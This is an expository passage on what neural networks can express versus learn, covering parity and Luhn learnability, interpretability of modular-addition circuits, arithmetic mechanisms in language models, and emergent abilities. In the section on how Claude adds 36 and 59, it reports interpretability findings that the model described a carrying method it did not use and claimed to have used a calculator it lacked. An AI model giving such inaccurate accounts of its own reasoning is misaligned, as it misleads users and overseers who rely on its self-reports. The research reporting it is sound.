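A network written from rules does poorly on digits because its writer has to specify what each unit should do. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to do the writing. A user describes a fuzzy task in words, such as "classify if this is urgent", and a language model called the compiler turns the description into a small file. A much smaller language model, called the interpreter, then applies the file to each message on the user's own computer.

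The compiler works in two steps. A language model first restates the description clearly and adds a few examples. Another model reads both texts and produces an adapter, a set of extra weights that changes how the interpreter behaves. It does not choose these weights one by one. For each type of layer there are 64 pairs of ready-made matrices, and the model decides how to mix them:

*A* = α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + … + α₆₄*A*₆₄

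It mixes the matrices *B*₁ to *B*₆₄ in the same way, and *A* and *B* together give the change to one layer of the interpreter. Gradient descent set both the ready-made matrices and the rule that turns a description into the numbers α, while the interpreter's own weights stayed fixed. GPT-5.2 generated the 10 million training examples, each with a description, an input and the right output.

On descriptions that were not in the training data, the interpreter gave exactly the expected output in 73.8% of cases. Without the compiler it scored 9.8%, and a model about fifty times its size scored 68.7% when given the description directly. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, however, the compiled version scored 50.7% and the large model 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write Python for 100 of the tasks. For 33 of them, the Python failed on all four test inputs, and the compiled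 versions got 63.6% of those inputs right. This suggests that the weights can handle cases that generated code misses, but the comparison overstates their advantage because it uses only tasks on which the code failed completely.

For the user, this is specification, because they describe what they want and receive a program without supplying training data. But the description leaves some cases open. The word "urgent", for example, does not determine whether a message asking for a signature by next Tuesday counts, so the compiler settles such cases using what it learned from its 10 million examples. The Cajal compiler comes with a proof that the weights implement the program. No such proof is possible here, because the description doesn't fix every answer, so the only standard is agreement with the outputs of GPT-5.2. When people worked out the answers to 100 test cases from the descriptions,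 they agreed with those outputs in 92.

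## Rules that can be written but are hard to learn from examples

Trained digit readers are much better than those language models have written, but networks trained on the Luhn check do no better than guessing. A language model can write a network with the same architecture that checks every card number correctly. A function is expressible in an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if a particular training procedure, given particular data, reaches such a setting.

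Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, built a compiler for studying the gap between writing a rule and learning it from examples. It turns small programs into transformer weights, which shows that the architecture can represent a program even if training fails to find it. One test case is parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used the compiler to start a transformer from correct parity weights and compared it with transformers started from random weights. All of them fitted the training strings perfectly. On longer strings, the compiled start scored 100%, while the random starts scored 56.4% with the ordinary loss and 60.4% with a loss that also rewards weights with a short description. The compiled weights needed about 870 bits by that measure and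 the trained ones 2.8 million. Gradient descent from random weights did not find the compiled solution, even though it had the lower loss.

### Why a partly right guess earns nothing

A made-up checksum shows the difficulty. Call a string of three digits valid if their sum is divisible by 10. Of the 1,000 possible strings, 100 are valid. If the first two digits are 3 and 4, for example, the third must be 3. Whichever two digits are known, exactly one of the ten possible values for the remaining digit makes the string valid, so the chance of validity stays at 1/10. It also stays at 1/10 if only one digit is known.

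This matters for gradient descent because of how it calculates slopes. Suppose a network outputs 0.1 for every string, which is the best constant guess, and contains a unit whose output *u* depends only on *a* and *b*. With *y* = 1 for valid strings and 0 for the rest, the slope of the squared error for the weight from that unit to the output is

slope = −2 × average of (*y* − 0.1) × *u*(*a*, *b*)

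For every pair of *a* and *b*, the average of *y* is exactly 0.1, so the slope is zero whatever the unit computes from them. Learning two thirds of the right rule therefore predicts *y* no better than learning none of it. Handwritten digits are different because a dark pixel in the middle of an image already makes a 0 less likely.

The units of a real network start with random weights on all three digits, so they pick up a little signal, and a network could also memorise 1,000 strings. Neither helps much with longer strings. A 16-digit card number has 10¹⁶ possible values, and only all 16 digits together carry any information about whether it is valid. The Luhn rule's doubling step turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which includes each digit once, so for any fifteen digits, exactly one value of the remaining digit makes the number valid. Parity has the same property,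 because someone who knows all the bits but one still has an even chance of guessing the parity correctly.

### How little the slopes depend on the rule

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) turns this observation into a theorem about parity. For *n* bits there are 2ⁿ parity rules, one for each choice of which bits to count, and on random inputs any two of them are uncorrelated. The slope at a given setting of the weights depends on the rule only through the rule's correlation with functions that those weights determine. A function's squared correlations with all the parity rules add up to a limited total, so it cannot correlate strongly with many of them. With 30 bits, about a billion rules share that total. The slopes are then almost the same whichever rule labelled the data, so a learner that follows them gets almost no information about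 which rule it was. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the argument to families in which any two rules are almost independent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a version for the Luhn rule. Their family contains every rule that doubles some of the positions and leaves the others alone. These rules overlap slightly, and the proof depends on how much. Two unrelated rules that each accept 10% of numbers would both accept 1%. Two rules that differ in one position both accept 2%, because a number that passes one of them passes the other only if the digit in that position is 0 or 9, which count the same doubled or not. If they differ in two positions, the share is 1.2%. In general, the excess over 1% is

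0.05 × 0.2^*d*

for rules that differ in *d* positions and agree in at least one. For *d* = 8 this is about 1.3 in 10 million. Strictly it is a covariance, and a rule's covariance with itself is 0.09, so on the usual scale from −1 to 1 the correlation is about 1.4 in a million.

Now take *N* such rules that all treat one position alike, any two of which differ in at least *D* positions. The variance of the slopes across these rules is at most

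*G*² × (0.09/*N* + 0.05 × 0.2^*D*)

where *G*² limits how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. As numbers get longer, *N* can grow exponentially and *D* in proportion to the length, so the bound shrinks exponentially. At the length of a card number it is not very strict. For a set of 64 rules with *D* = 5, it comes to 0.0014 × *G*², about a sixtieth of the 0.09 × *G*² that would hold for any rules at all.

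The theorem is about telling the members of a family of rules apart, whereas a developer trains a network on one fixed rule. Some network might still learn Luhn, and one that happened to start with the right weights would already compute it. The theorem also assumes that all digits are equally likely.

The examples can contain enough information to identify the rule. Suppose that a hidden parity rule counts some of three bits, and that 110 is odd, 011 is odd and 111 is even. The first and third examples differ only in the last bit but have different labels, so the rule must count that bit. Since 011 is odd, the rule must then ignore the middle bit, and since 110 is odd, it must count the first. With more bits, the standard method for solving linear equations finds the rule quickly, as long as the labels contain no errors. The same method would recover a Luhn-type rule if the learner searched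 only the right family of rules.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that even gradient descent can learn parities in a feasible number of steps, given small batches and carefully chosen starting weights. Choosing those weights doesn't require knowing which parity is the target. The obstacle to learning parities applies to standard training from typical starting weights.

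### The same architectures, written and trained

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran the experiment. They had 15 small networks that Claude models had written from plain-language specifications, and for ten of the tasks they trained the same architecture on examples. They tried up to 12 combinations of learning rate, width and weight decay (a gradual shrinking of the weights), picked the best on validation data, and trained it from three random starts. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

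| Task | Written | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Luhn check, after 10.2 million examples | 100 | 49.3–51.0 |
| Day of the week in centuries not in the training data | 100 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Roman numerals from 1000, after training on 1–999 | 100 | 0 |
| Adding 8-bit numbers, after training on 1% of the inputs | 100 | 42.2–54.5 |
| Distances in 30 × 30 mazes, after training up to 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.005–0.15 |
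| Validity of filled Sudoku grids | 100 | 100 |

Guessing would get 50% on the Luhn task and 14.3% on the weekday task. For Luhn, making the networks four times as wide did not help, and neither did starting with only two random digits and working up to sixteen. In the table's Luhn results, half the training numbers were valid and half were invalid. When the digits were uniformly random, as the theorem assumes, the networks were again at chance.

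The weekday networks failed for a different reason. They trained on dates from 1900 to 2099, and each possible century digit had its own input, so the inputs for other centuries were always zero and their weights never received a gradient. Giving the century as a single number instead did not help; accuracy was 0.6–2.9%. Two centuries of dates do not determine how the calendar treats the others, so no method can learn the full rule from those dates without prior knowledge of the calendar. In the Roman numeral networks' training data, the letter M appeared only inside CM, in numbers from 900 to 999.

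The team had claimed that gradient descent could not find the Sudoku rule, and had predicted that at least one run would stay near chance. The networks reached only 52–60% accuracy in short runs of 8,000 steps, but after 30,000 steps all of them classified every test grid correctly, and the team withdrew the claim. Sudoku does offer partial credit, since two equal digits in one row are enough to prove a grid invalid. Luhn may also only need a longer run, but the short Sudoku runs were mostly a little above chance, while none of the Luhn settings showed any clear progress.

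The comparison is unfair because, as in Lehmann's puzzle games, the language model had read the rule and the learner had only data. The results show what someone loses by learning a rule from examples when the rule is available, which would rarely be sensible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that an ordinary program is simpler than either network for a rule that stands alone.

### Proving that the written networks are exact

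Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of the 15 written networks correct on every input in a stated domain. One of these, the weekday network, first needed a correction because the model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, which made the weekday wrong by one day for every date.

Rounding is the main complication. Computers usually store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and most calculations with them are slightly inexact. But the format represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, exactly. Most of the written networks use small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights. If the sizes of all the terms in a sum add up to no more than that limit, in suitable units, the computer can add them in any order without rounding. Running the network on every input and checking the outputs then proves that it is correct.

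For weekdays this means checking all dates from 1600 to 2399. Nobody can run through 10¹⁶ card numbers, but the network's first layer depends only on the sum of the digits' contributions, which is between 0 and 144. A program can follow these 145 possible totals instead, and it finished in 0.1 seconds. The second layer then has to pick out the multiples of 10. Weighted sums with a cut at zero can do this, because for a whole number *S*

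max(0, *S* − 9) − 2 × max(0, *S* − 10) + max(0, *S* − 11)

is 1 when *S* is 10 and 0 otherwise. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 147 hidden units are enough for any rule in the Luhn family, and the architecture has 192, so the trained networks did not fail for lack of room.

The proofs also show where a network stops working. One network, which finds shortest distances in a graph, is correct only up to a distance of 4,096. On a path with steps of length 5, the team correctly predicted that the first error would come at step 820. Testing would have been less reliable. When the team changed single weights in four of the networks, 567 of the changes made a network give a wrong answer on some input, and tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of those changes.

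Of the three remaining networks, one calculates income tax to within $1.90, and the other two interpret noisy signals, where no exact answer exists. To check that the models were not recalling familiar circuits, the team generated 30 new specifications at random, including check-digit schemes and calendars. For 25 of them, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network on its first attempt that the team could prove exact. The other five networks, all for tax schedules, were within 11 cents at every whole dollar. Such a proof shows only that a network matches its specification, so it would not detect that the specification used last year's tax table.

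### Rules with few relevant inputs

Parity is easier to learn when only a few of the bits count. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits in which two, three or four bits determined the answer. With a suitable learning rate, every kind could solve these tasks within 100,000 steps. When *k* of the *n* bits counted, the number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. This is close to the known limit for methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, which need on the order of *n*^*k* measurements.

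The error stayed flat for most of the training and then fell suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if training were a blind search. Barak and colleagues show that the slopes are slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies this difference before it affects the error. That difference is the small signal from units with random weights on all the inputs. It is of little use for Luhn, where every digit is relevant.

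### Supplying the intermediate steps

The parity of a long string of bits can be computed in stages that each combine only two values. For four bits, one can find the parity of each pair and then combine the two results. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer trained with gradient methods needs a great many training steps to learn parity from final answers alone. If the loss also covers the intermediate parities, and the model receives the correct earlier results at each stage, a single update is enough.

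In *ALTA*, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 20 bits. Trained only on final answers, the models could handle longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than any in training. A program would behave the same way if it counted the 1s and looked up whether the count was odd in a table that covered only the counts seen in training. Another program processes the string one bit at a time and works at any length. It needs 7 rules, compared with 31 for the counting program, but many more layers. So training does not always favour the program with the fewest rules.

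They then trained part of the network on the internal values that a compiled program produces at every layer. With this training, the network learned a version of the step-by-step program that works at any length, provided the program referred to neighbouring bits by relative position. A version that used absolute positions failed beyond 20 bits because position 21 never appeared in the training data.

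Multiplication follows the same pattern. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer on about 80,000 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the complete answers, and a larger model did no better. Both learned the outer digits and got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on many digit products and on everything carried over from them. Two changes solved the problem:

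- The training text first included the working, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers removed a little more of it in each round until only the question and the answer remained. Accuracy reached 100%.
- An additional loss made some of the model's internal values predict the running sum at each digit. Accuracy reached 99%, without any written working.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distant dependencies in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line. He arranges the products of all pairs of bits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights, trained on single steps for numbers of 2 to 6 bits, made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single steps perfectly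 but failed when repeating them on larger grids, so the layout alone was not enough. Building the grid also does part of the multiplication beforehand, and producing the training examples requires already knowing the correct rule for each step.

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, go furthest in designing the data. Each of their training examples shows one local step, for instance that 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. They prove that 40 such examples are enough to learn to add all of the roughly one million pairs of 10-bit numbers, with a high probability of making no errors. The proof assumes that the networks are infinitely wide, that the outputs of many of them are averaged, and that the examples are encoded so that they do not interfere with one another. Longer numbers require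 new training. Valiant had excluded teachers who use examples to spell out a program, and these examples come close to doing that.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* gives the learner less information. Its networks move over a grid of symbols, like a person doing sums on squared paper, and learn from recordings of what a correct program reads, writes and does next, without seeing the program's internal state. After training on 25 recordings of binary additions with at most 3 digits, some networks added 5,000-digit numbers without an error in the tests. Adding numbers that long can take 50 million correct actions in a row. For multiplication, 100 recordings with at most 5 digits were enough to reach 1,000 digits.

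Even these recordings fit more than one rule. The researchers constructed an incorrect addition program that matches the correct one on every input of up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct program. Many of the trained networks were large enough to hold the incorrect program, yet five out of six training set-ups for these larger networks produced a network that passed the long tests. The researchers do not know why gradient descent tends to find the rule that also works on longer inputs.

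## What training leaves inside a model

The networks that added 5,000-digit numbers without error probably follow a general method, but a test score can't prove it, because a lookup table and a calculation can give the same answers. To find out how a network gets its answers, researchers have to examine the computations inside it. They have done this most thoroughly with small networks that add numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock.

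### Adding numbers as angles

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 8 comes after 7, and nobody gave it a method for adding.

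The team then worked out from the weights what the network was doing. Its method also works on a 12-hour clock:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour, and store the angle's cosine and sine. For 9 the angle is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. For 5 it is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Combine these values into the cosine and sine of the total angle. The cosine is cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0.5, and a similar formula gives 0.87 for the sine. These values belong to 60°, the position of 2.
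3. Score every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle per number. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

On a single circle, neighbouring answers get similar scores. In the example, 3 scores 0.87, not much less than 2. A second circle with 150° per hour helps, because the wrong answers that do well on one circle tend to do badly on the other:

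| Candidate answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 30° per hour | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at 150° per hour | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The network for addition modulo 113 used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113, respectively. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. With only one circle, the scores would be 1 and 0.998.

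### Confirming the method by removing parts

Patterns in the weights may have little to do with how a network works, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies (the step sizes) from its outputs, the loss rose considerably. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that the output layer reads from the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

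The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The rest seems to be mostly noise, because the formula alone has a lower loss than the network. One line of trigonometry and a few numbers describe what more than 200,000 weights do. That description is close to a succinct algorithm in Seiller's sense, although the network only approximates it.

Later work found the same method in other small models. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) repeated the removal tests on models that had learned modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages, and again found that five frequencies were sufficient and necessary. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer had to look up the values of variables before adding them, and its units closely matched the predicted waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*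 (2026) found the same trigonometry in a model that answers by generating an image.

### Why the jump came late

The network learned its training pairs quickly but got most new pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking."

Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities to see what had happened before the jump. One was the loss on all pairs when they kept only the five frequencies, which shows how good the general method is by itself. The other was the loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies, which shows how well the network can do without the method. They found three phases:

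- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From pass 1,400 to 9,400, the general method grew. Removing the frequencies did more and more damage on the training pairs, although accuracy on new pairs barely moved.
- From pass 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains why the test score jumped only in the last phase. The memorised solution produces noise on pairs it has not stored, and this noise drowned out the general method until the memorised solution faded. The network had therefore been improving steadily for thousands of passes while its test score stayed flat. Networks learning parities with few relevant bits make similar hidden progress.

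The memorised answers and the general method both fit the training pairs, so training error alone did little to make the networks switch. Weight decay made them switch because it steadily shrinks the weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never switched. With enough training data, accuracy on training pairs and new pairs rose together, without the delay.

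Which frequencies the model learns depends partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete during training, with the random starting weights favouring some over others.

### Different methods for the same task

In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn different methods. Changing the architecture or training settings could produce what they called the pizza method rather than the clock method above. The pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, while the average of 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. The answer is 2 both times, so the network has to treat opposite directions as the same answer. If the two numbers are opposite, such as 9 and 3, their average is at the centre and has no direction,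 so the network needs other circles for those pairs.

The number of circles varies too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple networks with one hidden layer use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. The paper proposes that all these networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Their methods can still differ, because one program can implement several algorithms at different levels of detail. But someone who has analyzed one network can't assume that the next one works the same way, even if the two score equally well.

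### Partial rules in language models

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, and researchers have found less tidy methods there. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four openly available models, including two versions of Llama 3. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 units in each of the later layers of the smaller Llama were enough to produce the right answers. The team matched 91% of these units to simple rules. For example, one unit responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more probable.

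No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one rule adds a little to the score of every number between 150 and 180, another does the same for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third, so 158 has the highest total score and becomes the answer.

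Removal tests support this account. Accuracy was about 95% before any units were switched off. Switching off all the units for one type of rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where that rule applied, and by less on other sums. The model still got some of the affected sums right because other rules supported the correct answer. Slightly more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support.

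Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved copies of another model, Pythia, from different stages of training. The rules built up gradually, and the team saw no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. Whether such a collection of rules counts as an algorithm depends on the definition. It meets Knuth's conditions, and it is more compact than a table of the half a million additions with a total of at most 1,000. But it is much longer than the school method and, unlike that method, sometimes gives wrong answers. The team also notes that people chose which types of rule to look for, and that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

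### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The team looked for features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, and followed how they affect one another. The model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is about 92". The other finds only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

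When the team asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign of those steps. Claude learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but it learned to add through gradient descent, which rewarded right answers. Nothing in training made its explanation match its method. Written reasoning can still be accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers could see from its features that it did use the square root of 64. But for the cosine of 23,423, it said it had used a calculator, which it did not have.

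Claude also uses the rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems, such as when it predicts the year in a citation of a journal's 36th volume. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A partial rule can therefore be reused in different tasks, like a subroutine in an ordinary program.

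### Circles in language models

Other researchers have also found the small networks' circles in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which combines positions on circles with a position along a line. They propose that the models add by the clock method, combining the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum.

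*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses a general addition method for questions about hours, days and months. The model is a close relative of one of those in which Nikankin and colleagues found collections of rules. To find the month six months after August, it calculates 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. A small network can do this in one step by using a circle with twelve positions, but Llama reuses its ordinary addition, in which 28 units play a central part. The finding covers only one model and three kinds of question.

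These accounts are partly compatible. A unit that favours answers ending in 8 responds to every tenth number, so researchers can describe it as either a rule about last digits or a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Nikankin and colleagues think such waves are only part of the mechanism. Researchers still disagree about how much of a model's accuracy a short description can explain. The trigonometric formula did better than the small network it described, but nobody has shown the same for arithmetic in a large language model.

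### Deep learning as program synthesis

In January 2026, Zach Furman argued in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that the circle method is one example of a general pattern. He suggests that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, using a feasible amount of computation. A program here means a solution built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. His examples include modular addition and an image network where a unit for cars draws on units for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many categories share the same edge detectors.

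Furman's theoretical model is Solomonoff induction, which gives weight to every program that fits the data, and more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full. He thinks that gradient descent achieves something similar in a different way, and that this would explain three puzzles.

The first puzzle is how networks of practical size can represent complicated tasks. To approximate every function of *d* inputs to within an error ε, a method needs on the order of ε^(−*d*/*r*) adjustable numbers, where *r* measures how smooth the functions are. For 784 pixels, an error of 0.1 and *r* = 2, that is on the order of 10³⁹² numbers, but the small digit reader has only 26,506 weights. Useful tasks must therefore be a special kind of function. Furman proposes that they are the functions efficient programs can compute, because a network of moderate size can imitate any small circuit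 of logic gates.

Another puzzle is why networks generalise when they have room to memorise their training data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained the same image network once with correct labels and once with random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but with the correct labels it also did well on new images. Furman's explanation is that a short program can produce the correct labels, whereas random labels can only be stored in a lookup table.

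Finally, networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, often develop similar internal representations. Furman suggests that there are only a few good programs to find. The evidence is mixed. The clock and the pizza are at least related algorithms, but the hundred copies of BERT that scored almost the same on the standard test differed widely on sentences with swapped nouns.

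Furman names two gaps in his own argument. The first is how continuous weights can represent discrete programs. Changing a single instruction can change everything a program does, but if someone gradually changes the weights of a memorising network into those of one that uses circles, there is no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. The second is how gradient descent could find such programs, since known ways of searching for short programs take exponential time and gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position. Furman speculates that programs with shared parts lie close together in the space of weights, so that training can build complex programs out of simpler ones.

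### Objections to the hypothesis

One commenter objected that every trained network is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture are equally long, so Furman should say that training finds simple functions. Furman replied that gradient descent adjusts the weights, not the function directly. Two networks with identical outputs can have different gradients and so respond differently to further training. He therefore places an "effective program" between the weights and the function, but admits that nobody has defined it precisely.

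Another commenter brought up parity, which has a short program that gradient descent struggles to find. Furman agreed and added a stronger case from cryptography, which uses short programs whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A network with the right weights can compute such a program, but a learner that could find it quickly from examples would break the encryption. Gradient descent therefore can't be a general search for short programs, and at most finds those it can reach by gradual improvement.

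Others noted that architecture and added training images still affect how well networks generalise, which suggests that a preference for simplicity isn't enough. They also noted that higher accuracy has required enormous increases in computation. A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory objected to the name, which normally refers to practical techniques for generating programs. After Furman explained what he meant, the same commenter found the main idea almost obvious and asked what else networks could be doing.

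They could be collecting partial rules. Furman can count these as programs too, since they are simple pieces that work together, but then the hypothesis rules out very little. To test whether training prefers simple programs, researchers need a way to measure how simple an effective program is. In the modular addition network, the preference came from weight decay, and Furman acknowledges that it is unclear how far that explanation extends. The parity experiments by Shaw and colleagues are evidence against a general preference, because training did not find the short compiled solution even when the loss rewarded short descriptions.

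### A geometry of programs

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) work on the first of Furman's gaps. They start with Turing machines, whose instructions fit in a table, and replace each entry with probabilities. An instruction to always move left might become a 99% chance of moving left. Ordinary programs are then points in a continuous space of noisy programs, and each point has a loss that measures how badly its program fits the data.

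The shape of the loss around a correct program depends on which mistakes matter. For each entry *i* and input *x*, let *g*ᵢ(*x*) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry makes the output wrong. Murfet and Troiani prove that, for a polynomial with the same geometry as the loss, half the second derivative for entries *i* and *j* is

average over inputs of *g*ᵢ(*x*) × *g*ⱼ(*x*)

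Suppose there are two equally common inputs. Misreading entry 1 can cause errors only on the first input, in two ways, and misreading entry 2 can cause errors only on the second, in one way. The average is 2 for entry 1 with itself and 0.5 for entry 2 with itself. It is 0 for the pair because the program handles the two inputs separately. If the program never uses an entry, every average involving it is zero, so the loss is flat in that entry's direction.

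Two programs with the same outputs can therefore have differently shaped surroundings. Bayesian inference spreads probability over all settings that fit the data, so it favours programs with many near-equivalents around them. This makes precise Furman's claim that learning can distinguish programs that compute the same function. But flat surroundings don't always mean a short program. A machine that corrects its own errors needs extra instructions, yet its surroundings are especially flat because single errors do no harm.

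The worked examples are tiny machines, such as one that checks whether a string contains the letter A. The theory also describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, so the search gap remains. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) favour a theory that mostly predicts coarse statistics of training, as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Such a theory could predict how a model's loss will fall without identifying any program inside the model. They expect it to complement the study of internal mechanisms.

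The strongest evidence that trained models contain compact algorithms still comes from small networks trained on a single task, where researchers could replace the network's outputs with a formula without hurting performance. Whether large models also learn such algorithms is an open question, and the answer may vary by ability. Llama appears to have a compact method for counting months, while its subtraction seems to rely on hundreds of overlapping rules. For most of what large models can do, such as judging whether a joke works, nobody has a candidate algorithm to test.

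## Abilities of large models that nobody specified

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, could add three-digit numbers and unscramble words, although its developers had only trained it to predict the next token of ordinary text. People call such abilities emergent, a word that can carry three different claims:

- Nobody designed or trained the model for the ability.
- The ability appears abruptly as models get larger.
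- Nobody could have predicted the ability from smaller models.

In a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), Geoffrey Hinton said that a neural network has "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people". He was talking about design, and an ability that nobody designed can still grow slowly. Nobody designs a language model for trivia quizzes, but Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that scores on trivia questions improve steadily from early in training. A jump can also be both intended and predictable. If someone tests larger and larger digit readers on whether they get ten images in a row right, the score will rise sharply at some size, and anyone who knows the accuracy on single images can calculate where. Progress can also surprise everyone without a jump, by being faster than they expected.

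### Jumps with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it appears abruptly and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They also mention that the tasks are not explicitly part of pretraining, which bears on whether anyone designed the abilities.

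Addition became the standard example of an ability nobody specified. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats figures from earlier work in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues collected 137 abilities with a similar pattern.

One of their cases shows how hard these jumps were to foresee. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected this was because its architecture reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right but is about three times as large, later scored above chance.

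The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. In one experiment, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion weights. Soon afterwards, another team got smaller models with a different architecture to follow instructions.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

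| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

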